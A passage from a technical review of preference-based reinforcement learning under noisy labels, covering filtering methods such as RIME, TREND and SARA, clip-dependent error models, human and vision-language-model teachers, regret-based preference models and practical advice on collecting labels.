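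In Cheng and colleagues' runs, the threshold settled at 0.97 for two-legged walking and 0.71 for pressing a button, which correspond to predicted probabilities of 38% and 49%. On the button task, RIME was by the end training on almost no labels that the reward model disagreed with.

### Starting the filter with a trained reward model

A filter that depends on the reward model's predictions is least reliable at the start, and early mistakes affect later filtering. RIME therefore gives the reward model a *warm start*. During the exploration phase, this model learns to predict the exploration reward, rescaled to between −1 and 1. RIME then carries the policy, the critic and the reward model over into the main phase.

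When PEBBLE switches from exploration to learning from preferences, it keeps only the policy. Its new critic learns from a reward model trained on a few labels, some of them wrong, and can quickly destroy the skills the policy gained from exploration. With 30% of labels wrong, Cheng and colleagues saw performance drop sharply at this point on two-legged and four-legged walking. Warm-starting the reward model made the drop smaller and the recovery faster. However, a warm-started model initially scores novelty, which may have little to do with the task, so it may help more by protecting the policy than by spotting wrong labels.

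### RIME in scripted tests

Cheng and colleagues tested five error rates from 10% to 30%, with ten runs per setting. The table shows results averaged over the five error rates, with returns for the first three tasks and success rates for the others.

| Task | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | MRN | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 692 | 211 | 584 | 537 | 838 |
| Cheetah running | 605 | 341 | 424 | 539 | 602 |
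| Four-legged walking | 209 | 126 | 153 | 140 | 416 |
| Button press | 50% | 43% | 27% | 43% | 86% |
| Sweep into hole | 19% | 16% | 15% | 15% | 52% |
| Hammer | 26% | 11% | 12% | 6% | 42% |

RIME clearly led on every task except cheetah running, where it matched PEBBLE. SURF, RUNE and MRN, which all aim to learn more from each label, did worse than plain PEBBLE on all six tasks. In a separate test with an error-free teacher, RIME scored at least as well as PEBBLE on all four tasks, so the filter did little harm when the labels were good.

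A second comparison covers other remedies added to PEBBLE, with 30% of the labels wrong. "Dropping high losses" refers to adaptive denoising training, which discards the labels with the highest losses and increases the share it discards during training.

| Method | Two-legged walking | Four-legged walking | Button press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| Label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
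| Mean absolute error | 453 | 246 | 71% | 18% |
| Truncated cross-entropy | 548 | 234 | 36% | 20% |
| Dropping high losses | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

Label smoothing hardly helped, as might be expected, since it barely changes how strongly unlikely labels affect training. Dropping the labels with the highest losses came close to RIME on four-legged walking and the button task, but this filtering method had an advantage because its final discard rate of 30% matched the label error rate.

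RIME's components depend on each other, as this test with 30% errors and five runs shows.

| Components | Two-legged walking | Button press |
|---|---|---|
| None (PEBBLE) | 431 | 22% |
| Warm start only | 483 | 26% |
| Both thresholds, no warm start | 457 | 65% |
| Warm start and reversing | 492 | 35% |
| Warm start and dropping | 693 | 51% |
| All three | 741 | 80% |

On the walking task, which had only 1,000 labels, the filter barely helped without a warm start, and it lowered the return from 749 to 688 when 10% of the labels were wrong. The filter accounted for most of the gain on the button task, which had 20,000 labels.

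RIME's changing threshold also matters. The best of five fixed thresholds reached 468 on two-legged walking and 65% on the button task. A fixed threshold of 0.9, close to where RIME's threshold settled, reached only 256 on walking. A strict threshold seems to hurt when the reward model is still poor.

### How many extra labels the filter needs

The main tests used twice as many labels at error rates of 20% and above, and four times as many for the hammer task at 30%. Without these extra labels, RIME lost much of its advantage. With the number of labels fixed and 30% of them wrong, its return on four-legged walking was 117, compared with 125 for PEBBLE, and its success rate with the hammer was 2%, compared with 16%.

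RIME benefited more than PEBBLE from extra labels. When 30% of labels were wrong, doubling the number of labels raised RIME's success rate on the button task from 39% to 80%, but raised PEBBLE's only from 18% to 22%. In five of six comparisons, RIME did better than PEBBLE despite having half as many labels.

At higher error rates, even 10,000 labels were not enough. With 40% errors on two-legged walking, increasing the labels from 1,000 to 10,000 raised RIME's return only from 498 to 555. With 45% errors, it rose from 164 to 313. By the formula for near ties, 10,000 labels with 45% errors contain about as much information as 100 correct ones. RIME reached 217 with 10,000 labels that were wrong half the time. Such labels contain no information about the task, so a return of about 200 here is not evidence that RIME learned from the teacher.

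### Three networks that filter for each other

A network that selects its own training labels can reinforce its own mistakes. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) reduces this risk by training three reward networks that choose labels for each other. Each network picks the 60% of labels in a batch on which its loss is lowest. The first network's choice trains the second, the second's trains the third, and the third's trains the first. The networks start with different weights and train on the data in different orders, which keeps them from becoming too similar.

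TREND also uses one to three expert demonstrations, depending on the task. The policy first learns to imitate them, which replaces PEBBLE's exploration phase. The demonstrations then make up half of each training batch, dropping to a quarter after 50,000 steps, so part of the training signal never depends on the labels.

Huang and colleagues tested three robot-arm tasks with label error rates from 20% to 40% and five runs per setting. At the 40% error rate, TREND succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on all three tasks. PEBBLE and RIME did much worse, even with the same demonstrations. On the button task at the same error rate, PEBBLE failed completely, while TREND's three networks succeeded in about 40% of attempts without a demonstration. Adding one demonstration raised their success rate to about 90%.

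In a test with the hammer, networks that selected labels for each other did better than networks that selected their own, which still did better than PEBBLE. When 40% of the labels were wrong, about 80% of the labels that TREND selected were correct. Out of 100 labels, it therefore kept about 48 correct and 12 wrong ones, and discarded 28 wrong and 12 correct ones. If the remaining errors were uniform, the 60 kept labels would contain about five times as much information about near ties as the original 100.

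The selection rate of 60% matches the share of correct labels when 40% are wrong. Huang and colleagues recommend choosing a rate close to the expected share of correct labels, and found that a rate that is too high or too low can hurt performance. TREND therefore also benefits from a rough estimate of the error rate.

### Rewards from similarity to preferred behaviour

Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, avoid fitting pairs altogether. Their method, SARA, works with recorded experience in four steps.

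1. The program splits up the pairs and puts all preferred segments in one set and all rejected segments in another. The segments of a tied pair go into both.
2. One network encodes each segment as a vector. The program randomly divides each set in two, and a second network summarises each half as a single vector. Training makes the summaries of the two preferred halves similar to each other and different from those of the rejected halves. The division changes at every pass through the data.
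3. The trained networks summarise the whole preferred set as one fixed vector.
4. The reward at each step is the cosine similarity between this vector and the encoding of the behaviour so far.

In ordinary reward fitting, a wrong label on an easy pair produces one of the largest gradients. In SARA, such a label puts one poor clip into a large set of mostly good ones, and the networks can give that clip little weight. But splitting the pairs into preferred and rejected sets discards the record of which clips were compared. If the teacher prefers a poor clip to a terrible one and a superb clip to a good one, the poor clip goes into the preferred set and the good clip goes into the rejected set.

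Rajaram and colleagues flipped additional labels in six datasets and ran each setting eight times. The table shows normalised scores averaged over the datasets. The third column shows results for the Preference Transformer when it drops the labels with the highest losses during training.

| Added errors | Preference Transformer | Dropping high losses | DPPO | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.8 | 75.4 | 69.5 | 77.8 |
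| 10% | 77.0 | 73.5 | 68.2 | 78.0 |
| 20% | 67.0 | 71.3 | 55.3 | 77.7 |
| 40% | 61.2 | 64.4 | 51.7 | 70.7 |

SARA had almost no advantage without added errors, but its average stayed the same at error rates up to 20%. A significance test over the 24 combinations of dataset and error rate favoured SARA over each alternative. However, the test treats the combinations as independent, and each dataset appears in four of them.

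The same offline algorithm trained on the true reward averaged 76.2, less than SARA with 20% of the labels flipped, so a good score on these datasets is weak evidence of a good reward. The correlation between learned and true rewards is more informative. On one two-legged walking dataset, SARA's correlation was 0.84 without added errors and 0.81 with 20%, while the Preference Transformer's fell from 0.50 to 0.11. On one of the two kitchen datasets, SARA's correlation was close to zero at most error rates, yet its policy scored about as well as the others.

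SARA needs a fixed set of labels. Rajaram and colleagues leave to future work its use with an agent that keeps requesting new labels. RIME and TREND are still the main options for that setting.

### Errors that depend on the clips

People probably mislabel some pairs of segments more often than others. Li and colleagues therefore tested RIME with errors whose probability depends on the segments, at overall error rates of 10% to 40%.

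Similarity errors are more likely when the two segments are alike. In one version, the probability of flipping the label is the inverse of the squared distance between the segments' states and actions, capped at 1. Another version uses the distance between encodings learned by a separate network, which may better reflect how similar the segments look.

Feature-size errors affect pairs of segments that differ strongly in a chosen feature, such as the force at a robot's joints, on the assumption that violent movements make a segment hard to judge. The published formula can't be the whole rule, because its flip probability depends on which segment comes first, while the errors are defined so that order doesn't matter.

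Uncertainty errors affect the pairs for which the reward model's two predicted sums are closest. At an error rate of 40%, the program flips the labels of the 40% of pairs with the smallest gaps between these sums. The set of affected pairs changes as the reward model changes.

Hybrid errors combine uncertainty with one of the other criteria. The program gives each pair a weighted sum of the two scores and flips the labels of the pairs with the highest sums. For the feature-size hybrid, Li and colleagues tried several weights for each task and error rate and reported results for the weight they judged best, so this hybrid may look more harmful than it would with a fixed weight.

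The table shows final returns on cheetah running with 40% errors, averaged over five runs.

| Errors | RIME | PEBBLE | RUNE | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 309 | 234 | 296 | 71 |
| Similarity | 270 | 231 | 206 | 93 |
| Encoded similarity | 212 | 239 | 323 | 75 |
| Feature size | 114 | 135 | 123 | 136 |
| Uncertainty | 2 | 188 | 211 | 171 |
| Similarity hybrid | 0 | 280 | 240 | 73 |
| Encoded-similarity hybrid | 251 | 344 | 156 | 119 |
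| Feature-size hybrid | 79 | 56 | 119 | 96 |

In the most extreme case, RIME was the best method under uniform errors but learned nothing under the similarity hybrid, where PEBBLE did better than it had under uniform errors. Across three locomotion tasks and four error rates, the clip-dependent errors hurt RIME more than uniform errors did in 68% of comparisons. These comparisons include an artificial error type that is designed to get past RIME's filter by flipping labels where the model's prediction already leans towards the wrong answer. On two-legged walking, even this type did less damage than uniform errors.

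Simple similarity errors were often mild, probably because similar segments have similar true rewards, so reversing their order does little harm. On the button task, RIME handled large feature-size errors better than uniform ones, with returns of 2,907 and 1,238 respectively at a 40% error rate. Similarity and feature-size errors each affect a recognisable kind of pair, which may make them easier to filter out.

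### How often methods without a filter did better

Li and colleagues report that RIME was not consistently the best of the four methods in 94% of cases on cheetah running, 63% on two-legged walking and 56% on four-legged walking. The final returns in their tables give lower figures: if uniform errors count as one of eight error types, another method had a higher average than RIME in 81%, 50% and 28% of cases respectively. The published percentages may be higher because they reflect the whole learning curve, or because small leads for RIME were not counted as wins.

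On the robot-arm tasks, filtering labels with RIME gave a higher return than PEBBLE in 39 of 48 comparisons across the clip-dependent errors tested with both methods. The filter may have been more reliable on these tasks because they used 20,000 to 80,000 labels, while the locomotion tasks used 1,000 to 4,000.

RIME was also less dependable under uniform errors than its original tests suggest. On two-legged walking with 1,000 labels and 30% errors, Cheng and colleagues reported a return of 741 for RIME, while Li and colleagues measured 363 for RIME and 535 for PEBBLE. Results varied greatly between runs, so it is unclear which method is better on this task, but Li and colleagues did not reproduce RIME's large lead.

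### Why the filter misses these errors

RIME can detect a wrong label only if the reward model confidently predicts the opposite answer, but uncertainty errors occur where the model has no confident prediction. If the model gives the better segment a 52% chance of winning, a correct label has a divergence of 0.65 and a wrong one 0.73. Both are below the final threshold of 0.97 on two-legged walking, so RIME adds the wrong label to the training set. The wrong label's divergence is also far below the 6.9 at which RIME would reverse it.

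The model then learns the wrong answer and applies it to similar segments. When correct labels for such segments arrive later, they contradict the model's predictions, so RIME may drop or even reverse them. PEBBLE trains on those labels as they are, which may explain why it kept learning where RIME failed.

Concentrated errors also leave no correct majority among labels on the affected pairs. If 40% of labels are wrong and the errors are spread uniformly, three of every five labels on similar pairs are right, so with enough labels the correct ones can outweigh the wrong ones. If the same number of errors falls on the 40% most uncertain pairs, every label there is wrong, so the ranking of those pairs reverses and extra labels on them reinforce the mistake.

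TREND's exchange should help when one network is wrong and another is right. It should offer less protection if all three are uncertain about the same pairs, but Li and colleagues couldn't test TREND because its code was not public. Uncertainty errors are a harsh test because they depend on the reward model's own predictions, which no teacher sees, though people may well find some of the same pairs difficult.

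### Remedies that don't rely on the reward model

Knowing which pairs are likely to be mislabeled helps. Li and colleagues used the information that errors were more likely on similar segments to train their program on only the least similar pairs. Keeping a share of pairs equal to the true share of correct labels worked better than RIME alone on two-legged walking at every error rate tested. Keeping only the least similar half, which doesn't require knowing the error rate, helped at error rates of 30% and 40%. In a real project, the designers would first have to find out what kind of mistakes their teacher makes.

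A prior reward is another source of information. MRN mostly failed on the button task when the teacher made mistakes. Cao and colleagues added a programmed prior, which raised MRN's success rate to 98.8% with 10% wrong labels, but only to 46.0% with 15%.

*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tolerates wrong labels without identifying them. The method starts with a large set of possible rewards and removes those that contradict the teacher's labels. If a reward had to agree with every label, one mistake would permanently remove the true reward, so the method allows a fixed number of wrong labels per batch. With batches of ten and an allowance of three, a reward stays in the set if it agrees with at least seven labels. The true reward is therefore kept as long as no batch contains more than three errors, regardless of which pairs are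 mislabeled.

The allowance has to be well above the average error rate. If errors are uniform at 20% and the allowance is three per batch of ten, a batch exceeds it 12% of the time, so the true reward has a 72% chance of being removed within ten batches. A larger allowance removes fewer false rewards per batch, so it requires more labels. Xie and colleagues' robots chose actions by planning ahead with a model of the environment, so the tests don't show how well the method would work with a replay buffer and a critic. *RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) uses the same idea to train policies directly on preferences, and reports strong results with up to 30% wrong labels.

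A label that looks wrong may also come from a teacher whose preferences differ from the others'. A filter might discard such minority labels as errors. *PrefMoE* keeps them and trains several reward networks, which it combines using weights that depend on the behaviour being scored. The model can then represent conflicting preferences without averaging them into a single reward.

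## How people and AI models differ from scripted teachers

A scripted teacher's error rate is known exactly because its programmer sets it. With a person, researchers can only count how often the answers contradict a reward formula, and when they do, either the person or the formula may be wrong. This uncertainty affects every method that assumes an error rate, including filters for wrong labels.

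### What people have taught

Experiments with human teachers are fairly rare. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half tested their methods on people other than their own authors. Of the studies with human participants, only 41% included non-experts. The table lists some of the main experiments.

| Experiment | Teachers | Task | Labels |
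|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Contractors | Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task |
| Lee and colleagues (PEBBLE) | The researchers | Swinging a pole on a cart | 50 |
| | | Waving a front leg | 200 |
| | | Backflip | 50 |
| | | Walking on two legs | 200 |
| Cheng and colleagues (RIME) | Five students | Backflip | 100 each |
| Muslimani and Taylor (SDP) | 16 people | Swinging up a pendulum | 40 |
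| | | Swinging up a pole on a cart | 48 |

The contractors in Christiano and colleagues' 2017 study read one or two sentences about each task before they started. On the robot tasks, the researchers compared 700 of the contractors' labels with 350, 700 and 1,400 labels from an error-free script. The human labels worked better than the scripted ones on the four-legged robot. On the other robot tasks, a human label was roughly 50 to 100% as useful as a scripted one. Each human result comes from a single run, so the estimate for any one task is uncertain.

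In the PEBBLE experiments, the researchers watched one-second clips and spent at most an hour on each behaviour. They also taught variations, such as waving a different leg or spinning in the opposite direction. This is good evidence that the labels determined the behaviour, because exploration alone would not produce whichever variation the teacher wanted. The researchers presented the results as video because the original benchmarks don't define these behaviours.

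PEBBLE learned a backflip from 50 labels, compared with 900 in a 2017 experiment. The learner, the exploration phase and the rule for selecting queries all changed between the two experiments, but the labeler may also account for part of the difference. A researcher who knows how a reward model learns may give more useful labels than someone without that knowledge.

SDP's participants were less specialised, although 12 of the 16 had a background in AI or machine learning. Each taught both SDP and plain PEBBLE, and a trial on one task lasted 60 to 90 minutes. At four seconds per answer, 48 labels for each method take about six minutes in total, so participants must have spent most of the trial on other things, such as instructions and waiting for the agent to train. On the cart task, SDP performed about as well with human teachers as with scripted ones. Muslimani and Taylor found no significant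 differences by gender, age, education or computing background, but with so few participants they could have detected only very large ones.

Crowd-sourcing provides far more labels. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used a purpose-built labelling platform to collect crowd-sourced feedback on more than 15 million steps of recorded behaviour across more than 30 tasks. Agents trained offline on this feedback were competitive with agents trained on hand-designed rewards. However, many of the recordings come from D4RL, where an offline algorithm can do well even with a wrong reward, a tendency known as the survival instinct. Yang and colleagues ran their main tests of FB-PbRL on other data to avoid this problem. The crowd-sourced labels are evidently usable, but these results are weak evidence that they are accurate.

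### How often people contradict a reference reward

Cheng and colleagues collected human labels while testing RIME, their method for filtering out wrong labels. They recruited five students from unrelated fields who knew nothing about robotics, and told them only that the agent should learn to do backflips. Nearly 40% of the students' labels contradicted a reward formula that experts had written for the same task.

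For each student, the researchers started RIME and PEBBLE at the same time, waited until both programs had clips ready, and shuffled the pairs together so that the student didn't know which program a pair came from. Each program received ten labels per session for ten sessions, and the researchers didn't mix labels from different students. RIME learned to do consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

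This success would be surprising if 40% of the labels were random errors. If every label had the same 40% chance of being flipped, 100 labels would contain about as much information on close pairs as four correct ones, and it's hard to believe that an agent could learn a backflip from so few.

The students' contradictions were therefore probably not uniform. They may have fallen mostly on pairs that were nearly tied, where a wrong answer does little harm. The students may also have had a consistent idea of a good backflip that differed from the formula. Haste could explain some of the rest, since labelling took about five minutes in total, which is three seconds per answer for 100 labels, or half that if the time covers both programs.

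Contradictions were even more common in human labels for a simulated hand that manipulates a pen. Yang and colleagues compared the labels in two existing datasets with the task's true reward. The labels contradicted the reward 60% of the time for recordings of human demonstrations, and 55% for a mixture of demonstrations and runs of a policy that imitates them. The human-labelled data for this task consist of 100 pairs of 100-step clips. Random labels would contradict the reward on 40 to 60 of the 100 pairs about 96% of the time, so neither figure is clearly worse than chance.

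Even so, FB-PbRL and DPPO reached normalised scores of 70 to 89 on these tasks. The recordings probably explain much of this. For the pen tasks, Yang and colleagues added a component to FB-PbRL that imitates recorded actions, and an agent that copies competent behaviour can score well even with uninformative labels. But LiRE, an offline method that combines comparisons into ranked lists, scored only 4.5 and 14.4 despite good recordings. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its need for clips that appear in several comparisons.

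They treat the contradictions as noise and conclude that poor labels limited their method. This conclusion follows only if the labellers were trying to judge what the true reward measures.

### When a contradiction is not an error

A person may want something that the reward formula leaves out, such as the two-legged gait that people taught PEBBLE's walking robot. Suppose a one-legged clip has a slightly higher true return than a two-legged one. If a person prefers the two-legged clip, a researcher counting disagreements with the true reward would record an error, even though labels of this kind correct the gait.

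People may also care about several things at once. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, give the example of a robot setting a table, which should arrange the cutlery properly, avoid breaking plates, keep knives pointed away from people and not take too long. If one run is faster and another safer, it isn't obvious which is better. The same person may judge one pair by speed and the next by safety. A reward model with a single score then receives conflicting labels, even though each answer was reasonable.

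Their method lets annotators name the criteria in their own words and compare two complete runs on each one. A single reward model takes the criterion as text along with the run. For a criterion $l$ and two runs $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, the predicted probability of preferring the first is

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \mid l)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(\tau_1,l)-r(\tau_2,l))}}$$

Because the criterion is text, labels about "speed" can also inform scores for "efficiency". The policy learns to reproduce recorded behaviour given that behaviour's scores on all the criteria. At test time, the user asks for high scores. The criteria can change between rounds, for example from completing the first stage of a task to doing it neatly.

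On four physical and two simulated tasks, this method did 38 percentage points better than methods that used success labels or a single overall preference. The policy also benefited from getting separate scores instead of one total, so the clearer questions may explain only part of the gain.

### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

Even a person who wants exactly what the reward formula describes may contradict it, because people may not compare clips by adding up rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, propose that people judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour from the same starting point. This shortfall is the clip's *regret*. If the environment has no randomness and future rewards are not discounted, it equals

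$$\text{regret}=V^*(s_0)-\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t+V^*(s_H)\right]$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the return that the best policy would collect from state $s$, and $s_0$ and $s_H$ are the first and last states of the clip. The bracket adds what the agent earned during the clip to the best it can still earn afterwards. The probability of preferring clip A to clip B is then

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{regret}_B-\text{regret}_A)}}$$

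Suppose a robot has to reach its charger and receives a penalty of 1 for each step on clean floor and 2 for each step in mud. In clip A, the robot starts in mud and takes five steps along the best route, which leaves it on clean floor ten steps from the charger. In clip B, it starts on clean floor ten steps from the charger and takes five steps in the wrong direction.

| Clip | Summed reward | Best return from the start | Best return from the end | Regret |
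|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: through mud, right direction | −10 | −20 | −10 | 0 |
| B: clean floor, wrong direction | −5 | −10 | −15 | 10 |

A teacher who follows the summed-reward model picks B 99.3% of the time, while one who follows the regret model picks A more than 99.9% of the time. An error-free scripted teacher also picks B, so a person who picks A appears mistaken, even though both apply the same reward and the person correctly judges which robot is behaving sensibly.

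Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people recruited online, who learned the rules of a delivery game on a grid and then compared short segments of a vehicle's route. Regret predicted their choices better than summed reward did, and rewards fitted with the regret model produced better policies. Knox and colleagues also proved that unlimited labels based on regret determine the reward well enough to recover the best behaviour, whereas labels based on summed reward sometimes don't. Summed-reward labels fail, for example, in a race to a goal with a fixed penalty per step, because any two segments of equal length have the same sum.

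One reason for caution is that the participants had learned the rules of a small game, in which the best route is fairly easy to see. Someone watching a robot hand turn a pen may have no idea how well the hand could do from its current position. If they expect too much of it, they will see mistakes where there are none.

Regret is also harder to fit because it depends on the best policy's values, which depend on the reward the program is trying to learn. In principle, the program has to solve the task again every time its estimate of that reward changes, so practical methods need approximations. CPL avoids this by training the policy directly, under a closely related assumption about teachers.

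Using the wrong model may do less damage than the example suggests. Under the formula above, regret is the sum of the shortfalls at each step, and the best action has a shortfall of zero. If people judge by regret and the program fits summed rewards, it learns to score the best action in each state at zero and all other actions below zero. The policy with the highest total score is still the best one. But the scores would differ from the benchmark's rewards, so a low correlation with the true reward would not prove that the labels were bad. Comparisons also don't determine the overall level of the scores, so an agent that can end its episodes early could still learn the wrong policy.

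### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text, so it can label comparisons in place of a person. RL-VLM-F, which Wang, Sun and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives such a model two images of the agent's behaviour and a written description of the goal. In the first call, the model writes a free-form analysis of the images, and in the second, it turns the analysis into a label. RL-VLM-F then fits a reward model to the labels with the usual Bradley–Terry formula.

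According to *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, asking the model for comparisons worked better on every task tested than asking it for a numerical score. It also worked better than using the similarity between an image and the task description as the reward. Comparing therefore seems easier than scoring for these models too.

A single image shows whether a drawer is open or a pole is upright, but not how fast a robot is moving. Judging still images therefore suits tasks where progress is visible in one image. Later work gave the model more context by drawing the path taken onto the final image.

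Li and colleagues measured how often such labels are wrong, using three sizes of the model Qwen2.5-VL as teachers. They tested CartPole, where the agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart, and Soccer, where a robot arm moves a ball into a goal. They also trained agents on labels with the same share of errors, but with the errors placed uniformly at random.

| Task | Model size (billion parameters) | Wrong labels | Return with the model's labels | Return with uniform flips |
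|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 7 | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole | 32 | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole | 72 | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer | 7 | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Soccer | 32 | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer | 72 | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

The smallest model was wrong almost half the time on CartPole (first row), yet its agent learned the task, while an agent trained with uniform flips at the same rate failed completely. No agent solved Soccer. The larger models had only one run each, so the differences between their returns may be due to chance. On Soccer, for example, the return was lower with the largest model's labels than with the middle one's, although the largest model made fewer errors.

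Li and colleagues also report that agents learned CartPole faster with the smallest model as teacher than with the stronger ones, and suggest that a noisier teacher can sometimes be more effective. This evidence is weak because the stronger models had only single runs, and the agent taught by the largest model had the best final return of the three.

### How an agent can learn from labels that are 46% wrong

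The likely explanation is that the smallest model made most of its mistakes on pairs of similar images, as Li and colleagues observed. Suppose that 10% of the pairs show a clear difference, such as an upright pole and a fallen one, and that the model gets 5% of these wrong. In the other 90%, the angles are so close that it might as well flip a coin. The overall error rate is then

$$0.1\times 5\%+0.9\times 50\%=45.5\%$$

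which is almost exactly the measured rate. Out of 1,000 labels, 100 are about clear pairs, and 95 of those are right. If uniform flips struck 45.5% of all labels, only 54 or 55 of the labels on clear pairs would be right, which is barely a majority. The error rates are the same, but the first set of labels shows plainly that an upright pole is better than a fallen one.

The wrong labels on similar pairs do little harm. Each label raises one image's score and lowers the other's. Because the same network scores both images, and they are nearly identical, the two changes mostly cancel. Random answers about close pairs also average out to a tie, which is nearly correct. The resulting reward is imprecise about small differences in angle but right about large ones, which is enough to keep a pole from falling.

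Learning failed on Soccer at the same error rate. Li and colleagues note that the task requires an understanding of three-dimensional space and that the goal sometimes almost hides the ball. The models may therefore have misjudged important pairs as well as close ones.

Errors by AI models aren't always less harmful than uniform flips. At the two lower error rates on CartPole, agents trained with uniform flips had higher returns than those trained with the models' errors. If that result holds over more runs, the larger models' few mistakes must have been more damaging than random ones. Reports on a teacher should therefore give the error rate separately for close and clear pairs.

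### Ranking several images at once

People find it tiring to rank many clips, but an AI model can rank several images in one call. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* tests whether this produces better rewards. It uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The teacher picks the best item, then the best of those that remain, and so on. With scores $S_1, \dots, S_K$, listed from the first-ranked item to the last, the probability of the ranking is

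$$P=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{S_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{S_j}}$$

For three images with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the correct first choice has a probability of 0.665 and the correct second choice 0.731. The whole ranking therefore has a probability of 0.49, compared with one in six for a random order. For two images, the formula is the same as Bradley–Terry.

A program can also split a ranking into pairs and train on those. A ranking of four images contains six pairs, and one of five contains ten. The experiment used GPT-5.6 Luna as the teacher on three robot-arm tasks, with five runs per setting. After exploring, the program made four queries in each of 182 rounds. The table gives the number of model calls per run and the final success rates. The oracle had access to the true reward.

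| Feedback | Calls | Opening a drawer | Closing a door | Pressing a button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pairs, one call each | 728 | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Single pairs, two calls each (RL-VLM-F) | 1,456 | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| Rankings of three | 728 | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Rankings of four | 728 | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings of five | 728 | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Rankings of four, split into pairs | 728 | 84% | 52% | 45% |
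| Rankings of five, split into pairs | 728 | 89% | 47% | 7% |
| Oracle | – | 86% | 100% | 88% |

Rankings brought no clear benefit. The only nominally significant difference between whole and split rankings was on the button task, where whole rankings of five led to 26% success and split ones to 7%. This difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, which raised the p-value from 0.045 to 0.405.

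Ten comparisons per call were no better than one, perhaps because the pairs in a ranking are not independent. If the model misplaces one image in a ranking of five, up to four of the ten pairs are wrong. Larger groups are also more likely to include images that are hard to tell apart.

Using fewer calls made training unreliable. With a single ranking of three per round, or 182 calls in total, success at opening the drawer averaged 49% and ranged from 0% to 85% across runs.

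The setup also favoured the teacher. The researchers chose tasks in which success is easy to see, moved the camera closer to the object and made the robot transparent so that it wouldn't block the view. They had to try several camera positions to find ones that worked, and the models struggled with grasping. In preliminary tests, a smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, led to no success on a reaching task. Even with these advantages, the agents were far below the oracle on the door and button tasks.

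### Collecting useful labels

Clips should be long enough to show the relevant behaviour and short enough to judge quickly. One to two seconds worked for walking and backflips. Short clips of a task with several stages can be hard to compare, because one may show the robot picking up a plate and the other putting down a cup, so Torne and colleagues show whole runs. Another option is to pair clips from the same stage. The object that matters should be visible throughout, and it is worth checking a few sample clips for this before training.

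Researchers should tell teachers what counts as better and what to do when two criteria conflict. The rule contractors followed for the walking robot in 2017 is a good model. They judged forward movement first and used height only to break ties. If nobody can agree on an order, it is better to ask about each criterion separately. Having a teacher compare about 20 pairs and then discussing the answers will often reveal that the teacher and the researcher have understood the task differently.

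The teacher needs separate buttons for "equal" and "can't tell". An "equal" label pulls the two scores together, which is right if the clips are equally good but wrong if the teacher couldn't see what happened. The program should discard "can't tell" answers but count them. If there are many, the clips or the instructions need work. An AI model should also be able to give no preference.

Repeating some queries shows how consistent a teacher is. If each answer is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, two answers to the same query agree with probability

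$$a=(1-\varepsilon)^2+\varepsilon^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{1-\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

Agreement of 82% means that about 10% of the answers are random slips, while a teacher with 40% random errors would agree with their own earlier answers only 52% of the time. This helps to interpret contradictions like those of the five students. Suppose a teacher contradicts the reference reward on 40% of pairs but agrees with their own earlier answers 82% of the time. If the teacher's settled preference differs from the reference on a share $q$ of the pairs, then

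$$0.9\,q+0.1\,(1-q)=0.4$$

which gives $q$ = 37.5%. Most of the contradictions then reflect a stable difference of opinion, and filtering them out would remove what the teacher was trying to teach.

Fifty repeated queries take three or four minutes but give only a rough estimate, since observed agreement of 82% is compatible with an error rate from about 4% to 18%. The formula also underestimates the error rate if the errors are concentrated on close pairs. For example, a teacher who guesses on half of the pairs and is always right on the others has an error rate of 25%, but the formula gives 15%. It helps to calculate agreement separately for pairs that look close and pairs that look clear.

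Repeated queries should come well after the originals, so that the teacher can't answer from memory, and should swap the left and right clips to reveal any habit of choosing one side. Swapping is essential with an AI model because, without random sampling, it will give the same answer to an identical query every time, even if that answer is wrong. Spreading the repeats over the whole run also shows whether a person is getting tired.

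A teacher who misunderstands the task can give the same wrong answer each time a pair is repeated, so checking for agreement between repeats won't reveal the mistake. A few pairs with an obvious answer, such as a robot walking and one lying on the ground, will catch a teacher who has misread the task or reversed the buttons. When several people label the same run, the program should record who gave each answer, because two consistent teachers may want different things.

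## Checking whether the agent learned what the teacher wanted

Ibarz and colleagues give four reasons why an agent trained on human labels may score badly: the reward model may fit the labels poorly, the agent may fail to maximise the learned reward, the person may mislabel clips, or the person may want something the score doesn't measure. With an error-free scripted teacher, only the first two are possible. If an agent trained by such a teacher earns a high return under the learned reward but a low return under the true reward, the problem is the reward model. If both returns are low, the agent has probably failed to maximise the learned reward.

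### Scoring against the true reward

B-Pref's relative score is called the normalised return:

$$\text{normalised return}=\frac{\text{average true return after learning from comparisons}}{\text{average true return after learning from the true reward}}$$

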